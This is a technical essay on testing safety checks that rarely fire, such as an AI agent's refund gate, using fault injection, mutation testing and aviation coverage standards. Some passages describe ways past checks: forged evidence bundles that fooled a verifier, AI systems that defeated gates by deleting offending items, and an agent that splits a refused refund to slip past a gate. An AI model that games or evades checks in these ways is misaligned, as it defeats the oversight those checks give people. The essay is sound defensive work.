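| Every route calls the gate | No route in the model bypasses it | The model includes every way to send a payment |
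| The inputs are true | How the program handles each value it receives | The ledger and approval service return correct values |
| The test covers every hazardous state | The gate refuses every state that the property names | The property names every hazardous state |
| The refusal branch runs as written | It returns BLOCK whenever the modelled trigger condition holds | The verifier is correct, and its rules match those of the real language |
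| The system obeys the refusal and stays safe | The modelled caller stops the payment | The real caller behaves the same way, and stopping the payment is safe |
| The running build and settings are the ones examined | Whether the compiled code matches the source, if the proof extends that far | The shop runs that build with the settings in the model |

A developer who relies on a proof to show that an unfired gate works should publish the exact property proved, a witness (an example in which the trigger condition occurs), and the proof's assumptions. For the refund gate, the witness should be an order whose full refund is above 500 dollars, not a made-up value for `amount`. Otherwise the proof may cover a refund that the shop's ledger can never report.

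## How can a rarely needed check be made to fire?

The witness for a proof of the refund gate, such as an unapproved order with a 900-dollar refund, can also serve as a test if the developer submits it and sees what the gate does. This is one of seven common ways to make a check fire, and they test different conditions of a working check:

| Method | Example for the refund gate | Conditions it tests |
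|---|---|---|
| Call the decision function | Pass it an amount of 900 and no approval | The refusal branch runs as written |
| Replace a dependency with a stand-in | Use a fake ledger that returns 900 | The refusal branch and, if the test starts from `issue_refund`, whether the caller obeys |
| Lower the threshold | Set the limit to 100 and request a refund of 180 | The refusal branch and whether the caller obeys |
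| Seed a hazardous case end to end | Request a real refund of 900 in a test account | All six, but only for that refund, route and build |
| Inject a fault | Disconnect the ledger during a large refund | Whether the gate covers the hazardous state that the fault creates, and whether the system stays safe |
| Run the check without authority to block | Log what the gate would have blocked in the live shop | The inputs, the hazardous states that occur, and the deployed build |
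| Hold scheduled drills | Repeat the test refund in the live shop every week | The same as the end-to-end case, including any recent change to the build or settings |

### Testing a 900-dollar refund

The refund gate looks up the amount itself, so to call the decision directly, the developer first has to move the comparison into its own function:

```python
def decide(amount, approved):
    if amount > 500 and not approved:
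        return BLOCK
    return ALLOW
```

A test can call `decide(900, False)` and confirm that it returns BLOCK. This takes milliseconds and would catch a misspelt `BLOCK` or a reversed comparison. The developer can also try amounts just above and below 500. But the test doesn't involve the ledger or the payment service.

Next, the developer could test the whole gate with a stand-in ledger whose `lookup` always returns 900. The gate blocks the refund, `issue_refund` returns "refused", and the validation report can record a firing. But the test would miss the gate's third defect, the split ledger lines, because the stand-in, like the gate, is based on the false assumption that `lookup` returns the full refund.

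Stand-ins are better at producing failures on demand. If the fake ledger raises a timeout instead of returning a number, the gate returns ALLOW, which shows that its error branch fails open.

Lowering the limit to 100 dollars lets the developer use the real ledger and an ordinary 180-dollar refund. The gate blocks it, which shows that a refusal stops a payment. But this method also hides the split lines. The gate would now block even a real 900-dollar refund, because its first line of 400 dollars exceeds the temporary limit. Afterwards, the developer has to restore the limit and confirm that the shop is using 500 again.

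The end-to-end test exposes the defect. The developer places a 900-dollar order in a test account and has the agent refund it without approval. The real ledger splits the refund, the gate reads 400 and returns ALLOW, and the money arrives in the test account. Submitting the same refund through `issue_batch` shows that this route bypasses the gate.

### Seeded cases for an engineering gate

The 32 cases that the gate in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* handled correctly were also of this kind. The gate runs an AI-written program that draws part of an aircraft wing, then reopens the resulting file in a fresh process and measures the shape. The suite included altered copies of a program that an engineer had already accepted. These copies produced real geometry for the gate to measure, so the suite tested both the gate's refusal branch and how the gate obtained its inputs.

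Those results cover the gate's decisions, but not what happens after it rejects a program. The plan gave the AI three attempts. If all three failed, a program written by an engineer would be tried, and if that failed too, the run would halt. In the real run, the AI's first program passed all 23 checks, so the later steps were never triggered, just as the 200 small refunds never triggered the refund gate.

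Another check in the same workflow did fire, on a case that nobody had seeded. It accepts a calculated stress only if the result stays nearly constant on a finer grid. The author had expected trouble where the wing part is clamped and had excluded that area. The highest remaining stress was at the opposite end, where it changed by 26% when the limit was 5%. The check passed none of the four stress criteria, although the stress was only about half the permitted maximum. A test suite written in advance would probably have missed this case, because its author would have chosen the cases based on the same expectations.

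### Fault injection on a surgical robot

Fault injection means deliberately creating a fault or hazardous state to see whether the check responds. Engineers used it long before AI agents existed. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes its use on RAVEN II, an open-source research robot for remote surgery. When one of the robot's checks detects a motor command above a safe current, the control software stops sending a regular signal to a separate safety processor, which then triggers an emergency stop.

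The researchers first listed ways in which the robot's control could become unsafe and traced each to possible causes. They turned these into 45 scenarios and ran 2,146 injections while the robot repeated a recorded surgical movement. In 23 of the scenarios, they corrupted the surgeon's inputs or the control calculations:

| What happened | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| The current check fired and the robot stopped | 9 |
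| The robot moved unexpectedly, hit something or damaged its cables | 6 |
| The robot stopped responding, without potential harm | 4 |
| Nothing | 3 |
| Not accounted for in the paper | 1 |

The work also revealed missing checks. RAVEN II's specification required the safety processor to monitor the motors and brakes, but the robot was built without this monitoring. Nothing monitored the start-up sequence either, and during start-up one injected fault drove an instrument into the floor of the surgical field. Someone who read only the code of the current check would have found neither gap.

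But most of the 2,146 injections were uninformative. Many injected values were within the normal range and had no visible effect. In other runs, the robot crashed or stopped before logging was complete.

### Did the hazard occur?

In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) test trained models that control simulated robot arms. They record separately whether a test requested a fault, whether the fault occurred, and whether the robot then faced the intended hazard. For example, a test might change when one arm releases an object during a handover. If the run ends before the handover, the fault occurred but the robot never faced the hazard.

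Tian and colleagues injected 1,600 faults of eight kinds across six tasks. Every fault occurred, but the robot met the intended hazard in only 1,230 runs (77%):

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Met the hazard and broke a safety rule | 699 |
| Met the hazard without breaking a safety rule | 531 |
| Did not meet the hazard | 370 |

Counting every run without a violation as a success gives a success rate of 56% (901 of 1,600). Among the runs that met the hazard, the rate was 43%.

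The framework has a separate label for valid runs that never meet the hazard, but the results list all 370 such runs as ordinary task failures. A reader who relied on the label to find untested cases would conclude that there were none.

More varied scenarios do not replace deliberate faults. In a separate comparison, Tian and colleagues ran 600 tests that only randomised the simulated surroundings, and none broke a safety rule, whereas 182 of the 515 valid tests that EAST generated did.

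The final outcome can also be misleading. In 82 of EAST's valid tests, the robot completed its task but broke a safety rule on the way. In one, it released a container in the wrong place and later got it onto the plate. A developer who checks only the test account's final balance could miss an improper refund that another process had reversed.

### Was it really a refusal?

Even when the hazard occurs and the action stops, the check may not have detected the hazard. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that decide whether an agent's action is authorised. Each model was given the same operation with different evidence of permission, so it could not do well by, for example, blocking every refund. Three security experts labelled the cases.

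One model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to explain its decision in a structured format. None of the 80 forbidden operations went through, but the model correctly denied only 22 of them. The software blocked the other 58 only because it could not read the model's answer. Of the 80 permitted operations, 10 went through.

The unreadable answers had been hiding the model's mistakes. When the researchers forced the model to use the right format, it again stopped all 80 forbidden operations and now allowed 71 of the permitted ones. In later runs with some randomness, the repaired version let through up to six forbidden operations.

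A payment service that rejects test accounts would likewise make the refund gate appear to work even if it didn't. The developer should therefore record the full amount in the ledger, the gate's output and the payment service's response, and repeat the test with a 180-dollar refund. If that refund also doesn't go out, the amount probably isn't the reason.

### Testing in the live shop

A developer can run a check in production without letting it block anything. For each refund, the gate records ALLOW or BLOCK, but the payment goes ahead under the shop's existing controls. Comparing these records with the full refund totals from the accounts would reveal the split-line defect as soon as a customer received a large unapproved refund.

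This approach uses real inputs and the deployed build, but the developer has to wait for the hazard to occur. If one request in 1,000 is an unapproved large refund, collecting 59 of them takes 59,000 requests on average. The gate also doesn't prevent any harm during that time.

Blocking can also change what the agent does next. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that logs from runs without blocking are generally not enough to predict how well a gate will perform once it can block. For example, an agent whose refund is refused might split it into two smaller ones that the gate allows. This reaction could not have appeared in the logs because the agent had never received a refusal.

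Scheduled drills cover changes made after validation. Every week, the developer submits the same forbidden refund and confirms that no money leaves the shop, much as engineers periodically proof-test hardware protection. A drill could detect a changed limit or a build option that removed the check. It can also include the people responsible for responding. In the nine-hour outage that Wu describes, a drill during quiet hours would have shown that the filter suppressed emergency messages. But a check that breaks just after a weekly drill can stay broken for a week.

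### When a trained model makes the decision

Some gates depend on a trained model's judgement instead of a comparison such as `amount > 500`. Suppose the shop also wants to block refunds that look fraudulent:

```python
if fraud_model.score(request) >= 0.8:
    return BLOCK
```

This code shows that a score of 0.8 or more leads to a refusal, but not which requests get such a score. Blocking one fraudulent request in a test therefore doesn't show that the check will block the next one. One successful test of the ordinary refund gate at 900 dollars supports a broader conclusion, because its code applies the same comparison to every larger amount.

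Ray describes such a gate by its miss rate, the share of violations that score below the threshold, and its false-alarm rate, the share of permitted actions that score above it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Both rates matter because a developer can reach a miss rate of zero by blocking everything.

Estimating the miss rate requires many triggered cases. If a gate catches 95% of violations, the chance that it catches 59 independent violations in a row is 0.95^59, or just under 0.05. So 59 triggered cases without a miss support a sensitivity of at least 95%, at 95% confidence. This is the zero-event bound with a miss as the event. By the same calculation, a single firing supports only a sensitivity of at least 5%.

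| Sensitivity to support | Triggered cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

If the developer allows for one miss, supporting 95% takes 93 cases. The developer should choose the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good invalidates the confidence figure. Submitting the same request 59 times, even with slightly different wording, doesn't provide 59 independent cases.

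The test cases also need to represent the violations that the gate will face. In the tests by Jing and colleagues, Qwen3Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 unauthorised operations and stopped the other eight. A developer who tried only one of those eight would have seen it fire and might have called it verified.

A model's error rate can also differ between sets of authorisation cases. With a simpler answer format, Qwen3.5-9B approved at most 17 of 80 (21%) forbidden operations described in ordinary language. It approved 261 of 448 (58%) forbidden requests taken from public examples for two access-control systems. A developer should therefore plan a separate set of 59 cases for each kind of violation that matters.

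Even a representative sample gives little assurance against an agent or attacker who searches for wording the model misses. Ray notes that a guarantee calibrated on ordinary cases does not automatically carry over to deliberately altered ones.

### Do stacked gates fail independently?

Developers often put several gates in a row so that one can catch what another misses. If two gates each miss 10% of violations and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the independence assumption on 1,119 labelled agent actions, of which the gates should have blocked 560.

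One gate used 174 fixed text patterns, and four others were language models acting as judges. Yang's main examples are one pair that combines the patterns with a judge and another that consists of two judges:

| Pair | Missed separately | Joint misses expected if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

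The second judge therefore helped much less than multiplication would suggest. Yang expresses the difference as an equivalent number of independent gates:

*n* = ln(*P*) / ln(*g*)

Here *P* is the joint miss rate and *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the pair of judges, *n* is about 1.3. For the patterns and the judge, it is about 2.1, slightly better than two independent gates.

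The judges may miss the same actions because they share a weakness or because those actions are hard for any judge to recognise. Yang could not separate the two explanations, and estimates of how much difficulty contributes ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. Either way, the shop would face the same risk of the judges missing an action together.

A gate's accuracy when tested alone did not predict how much it added to the stack. An extra set of patterns reduced the pattern gate's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting a referral to a human as a miss. But the extra patterns caught none of the actions that had got past any group of three judges. To find out how well a stack works, developers therefore need to send triggered cases through the whole stack and count those that every gate misses.

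Adding gates can also block requests that should be allowed. When Jing and colleagues placed a second model after Qwen3.5-27B, it removed the one incorrect approval among 1,215 requests but blocked 171 permitted requests that the first model had allowed.

Yang's results are limited because nobody tried to evade the gates, and an attacker who knew the patterns could avoid them. The pattern gate also missed 53% of forbidden actions in an outside collection about cloud systems and other areas that its rules did not target, compared with 6% in a collection that its developers had written and used to improve the gate.

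Yang also found that the provider had substituted a different model version for one judge in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was a field in the response that named the model. Developers who test a model-based gate should record that field for every test and compare it with the version in use, because the model can change while the gate's code stays the same.

### Dangerous hazards and artificial triggers

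Some hazards are too dangerous to create on purpose. When Alemzadeh and colleagues injected a constant motor command into RAVEN II, both arms jumped and their cables broke. Each broken cable took almost an hour to repair, so the researchers repeated the most damaging injections only a few times.

The developer can often keep everything before the check real and replace what comes after it. For the refund gate, a test can use a real 900-dollar order and the real ledger, with a substitute payment service that records requests without sending money. A separate test with a lowered limit and a real 180-dollar refund can show that a refusal stops the real payment service from sending money. Together, the two tests cover the whole route without risking a large payment, although neither covers all of it alone.

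Robot developers can use a simulation instead. Tian and colleagues did this, but acknowledge that contact forces, sensors and timing can differ on a physical robot, so a simulated test leaves some doubt about the inputs and about whether stopping is safe.

Another objection is that artificial triggers differ from real ones. The control software of the RAVEN II robot, for example, has to finish each round of calculations within a millisecond. One of the researchers' tools paused the program to insert a fault, and the pause alone made the instruments vibrate and move. For that part of the software, the researchers compiled the faults into the program instead. This avoided the delay, but the program they tested was no longer exactly the one the robot normally runs.

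A control run can separate the effect of the fault from the effect of the test equipment. Tian and colleagues paired each of their 1,600 injections with a run in which the injection changed nothing, and none of these control runs produced a false report of a safety violation. Developers can also base their triggers on real events. Alemzadeh and colleagues compared their scenarios with accident reports about a commercial surgical robot, and a shop could use past refund disputes.

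An artificial trigger is most informative when the check misses it. If an unapproved 900-dollar refund from a test account goes out, the gate has a defect, even if no customer ever places an identical order. If the gate blocks the test refund, it could still miss a real one that differs in, for example, how the ledger stores the order.

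## How can one tell which refusals the tests would miss?

A developer who has seen the refund gate block a 900-dollar test refund still doesn't know whether the tests cover its other refusals. One way to find out is to remove a refusal and rerun the tests. If they all pass, none of them depends on that refusal, and they would also miss a later mistake that disabled it.

This is a form of *mutation testing*. The developer makes many copies of a program, called *mutants*, each with one small change such as a deleted statement or a reversed comparison. The developer then runs the test suite on each mutant. The suite catches a mutant if at least one test fails; otherwise the mutant survives. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the suite catches, so it measures the tests rather than the program.

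*Refusal-site deletion* applies this only to the statements with which a check refuses:

1. Run the tests on the unaltered program, and stop if any of them fails.
2. List every statement that refuses.
3. Delete one of them.
4. Run the tests again and record whether any fails.
5. Restore the statement and repeat with the next one.

### Three refusals by hand

Suppose the developers have repaired the refund gate so that it adds up all the ledger lines and refuses when the ledger fails:

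```python
def refund_gate(request):
    lines = []
    try:
        lines = ledger.lines(request.order_id)
    except Exception:
        return BLOCK                                  # A
    if not lines:
        return BLOCK                                  # B
    amount = sum(line.amount for line in lines)
    if amount > 500 and not request.approved:
        return BLOCK                                  # C
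    return ALLOW
```

With only the original 200 small refunds as tests, all three deletions would survive. So the developers add two tests that expect BLOCK: an unapproved 900-dollar refund and a ledger timeout. All 202 tests pass on the unaltered gate. Replacing each refusal in turn with `pass`, which does nothing in Python, gives these results:

| Deleted refusal | What happens in the tests | Result |
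|---|---|---|
| A | After the timeout, `lines` is still empty, so B returns BLOCK | Survives |
| B | No test uses an order without ledger lines | Survives |
| C | The gate allows the 900-dollar refund, and that test fails | Caught |

The tests caught one of the three deletions and missed the other two for different reasons. B is untested. Without it, the gate would allow an order with no ledger lines, so a test with such an order would catch the deletion.

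A is redundant because B also refuses when the ledger fails, but the developers may still want to keep both. If each refusal returned its own reason, such as "ledger unavailable" or "no ledger lines", the timeout test could require the first reason and would then fail if A were removed.

Tests can also miss the deletion of a refusal because the refusal was unreachable. Suppose the gate had a fourth refusal, placed after C, for unapproved refunds above 1,000 dollars. C would already have refused all of these, so no test could detect that the fourth refusal had been deleted. No tool can recognise every such case, for the same reason that no analyser can decide for every program whether it halts. Someone therefore has to read the code.

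*Structural coverage*, the share of statements or branches that the tests ran, would have exposed B just as well, because no test ran it. But the timeout test ran A, so a coverage tool would mark A as covered, and only deleting A shows that no test result depends on it.

However, a test that catches the deletion of a refusal doesn't show that the refusal can happen in use. For example, a test with a stand-in ledger that returns 900 would catch the deletion of the original gate's only BLOCK. The tests would get a perfect score, but the real ledger, with its 400-dollar lines, could never trigger that refusal.

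### Hill's 112 refusals

In August 2026, Hill applied this method to the verifier that D'Erme had fooled with a four-byte file. (Its message "structural verification: PASS" refers only to its own checks on a bundle.)

The verifier adds a named reason to a list whenever it finds a fault, and accepts a bundle if the list is empty at the end. Hill counted each statement that adds a reason as one refusal and found 112. The project had 114 tests and 16 bundles that Hill had tampered with to show that the verifier could refuse. The deletion of a refusal counted as caught if a test failed, if the verifier stopped accepting an honest bundle, or if it stopped refusing a tampered one.

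The suite caught 37 of the 112 deletions. Hill could delete any one of the other 75 refusals, two thirds of the total, without a test failing.

On their own, the 16 tampered bundles caught 10 deletions, and they could not have caught more than 16. Deleting a refusal lets a bundle through only if that refusal was the verifier's sole reason to reject it, so each bundle can catch at most one deletion if the test records only whether the verifier refused. A developer who writes one bad example for each attack they can think of will therefore miss more deletions as the number of refusals grows.

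### Four false bundles

Before measuring anything, Hill had found four more ways to get a false bundle accepted, all of which still worked after he had merged D'Erme's fix:

- **Write a false total as text.** The verifier compared only numbers, so it skipped `"9999"` where it would have rejected `9999`.
- **Remove the check that recomputes a total.** Each bundle lists its own checks, and no rule required one for every evidence file. Without the check, the total only had to match some number among the recomputed results. AI systems that tried to defeat the gates in *Bounded Loops* used a similar trick when they deleted an offending item instead of repairing it.
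- **Capitalise a severity label.** The verifier weighted each failed security test by its severity and gave unknown labels a weight of zero. Changing labels such as "critical" to "Critical" on the failed tests lowered a vulnerability score from 0.45 to 0.
- **Delete an identifying code.** The verifier refused files with the wrong code but skipped the comparison if the code was missing.

Reading the code had not prevented these forgeries, partly because two of the rules were in the specification, which allowed non-numeric values to pass through and gave unknown severities a weight of zero. Someone comparing the code with the specification would have found that they agreed. D'Erme had questioned the severity rule during his audit, but Hill considered the finding refuted because the rule was in the specification.

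The comparison of identifying codes also worked correctly whenever it ran. To find the problem, a reader had to ask who decided whether it ran, and it was the person submitting the bundle. In the case of the removed check, the verifier was missing a rule, so there was no faulty line to find.

The tests had a similar gap because Hill had based each tampered bundle on an attack he had already imagined. One had a hash that didn't match its file, for example, but D'Erme had updated the hash to match. No test file contained the word "severity".

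### Fixing defects and testing refusals

Hill fixed the four defects and added a tampered bundle for each. The fixes required seven new refusals, and the suite caught the deletion of only two of them. It still caught the deletion of 37 of the original 112.

He then added 75 tests, one for each refusal that had survived the first run:

| Version of the verifier | Refusals counted | Deletions caught |
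|---|---|---|
| After D'Erme's fix | 112 | 37 (33%) |
| After fixing the four defects | 119 | 39 (33%) |
| After adding the 75 tests | 119 | 112 (94%) |
| Last version measured | 143 | 143 (100%) |

Each new test passes only if the verifier reports the exact list of expected reasons for refusing a bundle. Git for Windows, a program for copying and tracking code, changes the line endings of text files by default, which made the hashes in Hill's bundles stop matching. On such a copy, the verifier still refused all 20 tampered bundles, so a test that checked only for a refusal would have passed, but for 14 of them it no longer reported the intended reason.

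Hill acknowledges that most of the rise to 94% follows from the design. A test that requires a particular refusal's reason will fail when that refusal is missing, so adding such tests was bound to raise the score. It is more informative that the score did not move after the four fixes. A developer who responds to an audit by fixing each reported defect and adding a test for it may leave every other refusal as untested as before.

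New refusals also tended to be added without tests. The score fell on four occasions across the measurements, each time because the number of refusals grew faster than the number whose deletion the tests caught. Hill's release pipeline now repeats the deletions and fails if the score drops below 99%. The last full run took less than six minutes.

The final count leaves out three refusals that could fire only if a file became unreadable between two reads. Hill also deleted a refusal that could never fire because an earlier step already rejected the same files.

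### A perfect score from a failing suite

In Hill's first run after the four fixes, his program recorded all 119 deletions as caught, but the correct number was 39. One of the new rules had correctly rejected two real bundles, so two tests were failing before he deleted anything, and the suite failed after every deletion. The program now runs the suite before deleting anything and stops if a test fails, which is the first step of the procedure above.

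The list of refusals can be wrong too. The program finds refusals by searching for one form of statement, so it missed six places where the verifier rejects a bundle in another way. Hill also showed that moving four refusals into a shared function reduced the count from 143 to 140, and the 99% requirement would not have revealed the change. He has since made the program stop if the count differs from the expected number.

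### A refusal that nobody wrote

Deleting refusals can't reveal one that the verifier lacks. The refusal that should have stopped the false bundle was among the 75 survivors in three of the four forgeries. In the fourth, the removed check, the verifier had no such refusal to delete.

Even the version that scored 143 out of 143 accepted a bundle it should have refused. D'Erme replaced one of the bundle's files with a link to an identical file elsewhere on the computer. The hash matched, and the verifier had no rule against links leading outside the bundle.

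Hill wrote the verifier, designed the deletion program and chose the scoring rules, and all the registered bundles came from his projects. The 33% score is therefore weak evidence about other checkers. Hill also didn't establish that an input could reach each of the 75 surviving refusals. Probably few were unreachable, because he later found inputs for almost all the refusals in the program. The forgeries are stronger evidence than the percentages because Hill published the bundles and anyone can run the verifier on them.

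### Earlier work on unchecked code

Hill acknowledges that the method combines older ideas. Some researchers had deleted the statements that signal errors, and others had used mutation to evaluate checking tools, usually by altering the material the tools examine. Hill altered the checker itself and used its refusals as the units to count.

In *Checked coverage*, Schuler and Zeller (2013) measured how much code influences a value that some test checks. They traced each test's assertions back through the statements that contributed to the result. In one project, the tests executed 83% of a parser's statements but never checked what the parser produced, so its checked coverage was 0%.

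Schuler and Zeller note that this kind of tracing can't include a computation whose only effect is that something doesn't happen. When the refund gate blocks a payment, for example, a test may look for a payment and find none, which leaves no value to trace back to the gate.

In *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016), Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner emptied whole methods, the named blocks of code that make up a Java program. They called a method *pseudo-tested* if tests ran it but none failed when it was empty. In their example, a test adds 6 to zero and checks that the total is even. The test still passes if the addition does nothing, because zero is also even. Of the methods they could assess, an average of 11% were pseudo-tested in six projects with tests of small units, and 35% in eight projects with tests of the whole system.

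Their scoring would have missed the problem with the original refund gate. If a method returned true or false, they made it always return true, then always return false, and counted it as tested if either change made a test fail. The 200 small refunds would catch a gate that always blocks, so the gate would count as tested even though the tests would still pass if it always allowed refunds. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) puts methods like this in a separate category, "partially tested".

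Niedermayr and colleagues also rated validation methods as low in severity, reasoning that they don't significantly influence how a program runs. But a safety check does influence how a program runs when there is something to refuse.

Mutants can also fail to represent the faults that matter. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) studied 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. A mutant is *coupled* to a fault if tests that catch the mutant also catch the fault. Common kinds of mutant were coupled to 73% of the faults. Another 10% needed new or stronger kinds, and no mutant represented the remaining 17%. Still, test suites that caught more mutants tended to catch more real faults, and mutation scores predicted this better than statement coverage did.

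### Forcing a branch the other way

*Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, October 2026) tested individual yes-or-no decisions in 11 Java projects, with two outcomes per decision and 51,382 outcomes in total. For every outcome that the existing tests covered, the paper's tool, Veritas, forced the program to take the opposite one and reran the tests that had reached the decision. It counted the original outcome as checked only if the change altered the program's route, a test that had passed now failed, and the failure was attributable to that outcome.

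One of their examples is a function that decides whether two intervals touch without overlapping. Its test uses one pair that touches and one that overlaps. If Veritas forces the program to treat the overlapping pair as touching, a later condition detects the overlap and the function still returns the right answer, so the test passes. Adding a pair that is far apart makes the test fail under the same kind of forcing, even though the new pair covers no new branch. The new pair also catches a realistic mistake, `<=` in place of `==`, that the original test misses.

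The tests in the 11 projects covered 32,944 outcomes:

| Result of forcing the opposite outcome | Share of covered outcomes |
|---|---|
| A test failed because of the change | 79.8% |
| The route changed but no test failed | 18.2% |
| Veritas could not tell | 2.0% |

Even among the 2,609 methods whose outcomes the tests covered in full, a third had at least one outcome that could change without a test failing.

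Rahman and colleagues also examined why 12,822 mutants survived ordinary mutation testing. In 53% of cases, no test input made the change alter the program's route, as with deleting B from the refund gate. Those cases need a new input, because stronger assertions on the existing tests can't help. In the other 47%, the route changed but every test still passed, as with deleting A. A developer who deletes refusals should therefore also record whether any test reached each one.

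When no test fails after a change, the tests aren't always weak. The researchers examined 22 of the covered outcomes whose change no test had caught. Eleven needed a different input to reveal the change, and in two the change made a visible difference that no test checked. In eight, the change didn't affect the relevant result, and the last came from a fault in the measurement.

Forcing outcomes with Veritas gave different results from the older tracing method. Of the 8,419 outcomes that both could assess, Veritas alone counted 4,763 as checked, and tracing alone counted 482. Some of this difference came from limitations of the tracing tool, but all 482 could change without any test failing. Those 482 were 19% of the outcomes that tracing counted as checked.

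To see whether the gaps matter, the researchers planted separate artificial faults that didn't alter any branch condition. Depending on the project, places in the code controlled by an outcome whose change the tests didn't detect were 12 to 55 percentage points more likely to contain a planted fault that the tests missed. This is only a correlation, and the planted faults may differ from real ones.

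The projects were general-purpose libraries, so the 18.2% is not an estimate for safety checks. Veritas also leaves out the paths a program takes after an exception, so it would not have examined the refund gate's error branch, where the original version failed open. In about half of the cases where a test detected a change, the program crashed rather than producing a result that the test rejected. A crash shows that the change had an effect, but not that any test checks the result.

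### Deleting a rule from an AI agent

An AI agent's rules may be in its written instructions instead of its code, so there is no refusing statement to delete. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) has a language model rewrite the instructions to introduce a particular fault, such as "skip authorization checks", while keeping them plausible. A separate probe must be able to confirm each intended fault in the agent's behaviour. Otherwise, if the tests still pass, it might only mean that the agent ignored the new wording.

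Agents can also behave differently from run to run. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) runs every test three times and uses the majority result. One of its criteria for catching a mutant is that the altered agent successfully makes a tool call that the original specification forbids. For the refund agent, this would mean deleting the approval rule and checking whether any test leads to an unapproved large refund.

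*Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) disables parts of the ordinary software around an agent. All 43 tests passed on the unaltered software. Disabling each of five mechanisms made between 2 and 15 tests fail, and bypassing the mechanism that denies actions made four fail. The paper acknowledges that five changes are too few to show that the tests are adequate. These changes are also much coarser than Hill's deletions. If a mechanism contains ten refusals and the tests cover only one, disabling the whole mechanism will still make a test fail.

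## What do safety standards accept in place of a test?

Deleting refusals one at a time gives the developers a list of those that no test depends on. They could write a test for each, or keep some based on reading the code. Safety standards for aircraft, spacecraft and cars have rules for the same choice.

Developers follow DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, to get regulators' approval. They write their tests from the *requirements*, the documents that state what the software must do. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure those tests exercise, and must account for any code the tests missed.

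### Three coverage criteria

How much the tests missed depends on what the developers count. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain the three criteria in DO-178B, the previous edition, which DO-178C keeps. The refund gate's main decision shows how they differ:

```python
if amount > 500 and not request.approved:
    return BLOCK
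return ALLOW
```

*Statement coverage* means that the tests execute every statement at least once. *Decision coverage* means that every decision, such as the one after `if`, comes out both true and false. *Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, also requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. The refund decision has two conditions, so it needs three tests:

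| Test | Amount above 500? | No approval? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 dollars, unapproved | True | True | BLOCK |
| 180 dollars, unapproved | False | True | ALLOW |
| 900 dollars, approved | True | False | ALLOW |

The two unapproved refunds are enough for statement and decision coverage. But both tests would still pass if a developer had left out `and not request.approved`, so that the gate blocked approved refunds too. The approved 900-dollar refund catches that mistake. It differs from the unapproved 900-dollar refund only in approval, so the two together show that approval alone can change the gate's decision.

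A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2^*n*. Hayhurst and colleagues cite aircraft software with more than 36 conditions in a single expression. At 100 tests per second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, but MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

DO-178C requires all three criteria for level A software, whose failure could keep an aircraft from flying and landing safely. Level B software needs statement and decision coverage, and level C needs only statement coverage.

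Tests that achieve full MC/DC can still miss errors. The three refund tests would still pass if someone had typed 800 instead of 500, and they would miss the split ledger lines if they used a stand-in ledger. The coverage figure can also be wrong. *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study* (Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues, 2007), prepared for the US aviation regulator, reports anomalies in all three coverage tools that were tried with a prototype set of test programs.

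### Finding out why code never ran

When the tests miss some code, DO-178C requires the developers to find the cause. There are four main possibilities, and the refund gate could have an example of each:

| Cause | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | No scenario has an unapproved refund above 500 dollars | Add a test based on the refund policy |
| Missing requirement | The gate handles ledger failures, but the policy doesn't mention them | Write the requirement and test the code against it |
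| Dead code | A leftover refusal above 1,000 dollars follows one that already refuses everything above 500 | Remove it |
| Deactivated code | The gate has a separate limit for a country where the shop doesn't trade yet | Show that it can't run by accident |

The missing requirement would have exposed one of the original gate's defects. Whoever wrote it would have had to decide what the gate should do when the ledger fails. If the gate should refuse, the original error branch is wrong because it returns ALLOW.

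Dead code is there by mistake, while deactivated code is there on purpose and traces to a requirement. Pothon (2012) explains in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* that DO-178C has stricter rules for deactivated code than DO-178B. Developers must identify it during planning and design a mechanism that keeps it from running unintentionally. They may do less verification on code that they never intend to run in any configuration. DO-178C also introduces the term *extraneous code* for all code left in by mistake, including code that can run. Developers must remove it unless they can show that it is absent from the finished program and that their procedures will keep it out of future releases.

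If a test is missing, the developers have to write it from the requirements, not the code. Suppose someone reads `ledger.lookup`, sees that it returns the first ledger line, and writes a test that requires an amount of 400 and the answer ALLOW for a 900-dollar refund. That test passes and raises coverage, but it treats the defect as correct. A test written from the policy would require BLOCK, so it would fail and expose the defect. For the same reason, under official clarifications of DO-178B, code counts as exercised only if a test has compared its behaviour with the requirement.

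A gap in coverage can reveal a fault even when every test passes. In one of Hayhurst and colleagues' examples, the requirement is "A, and exactly one of B and C", but the programmer typed B in place of A. Four tests based on the requirement all gave the right answer. They would have achieved MC/DC on correct code, but they didn't on the faulty code. An engineer who went back to the requirement to write the missing test should notice the mistake.

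### What a satellite's unexecuted code contained

Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, applied this process to a C program of about 6,000 lines that controls the orientation of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite. They first tested the program against its specification, then measured which code those tests had missed and wrote more tests to cover that code.

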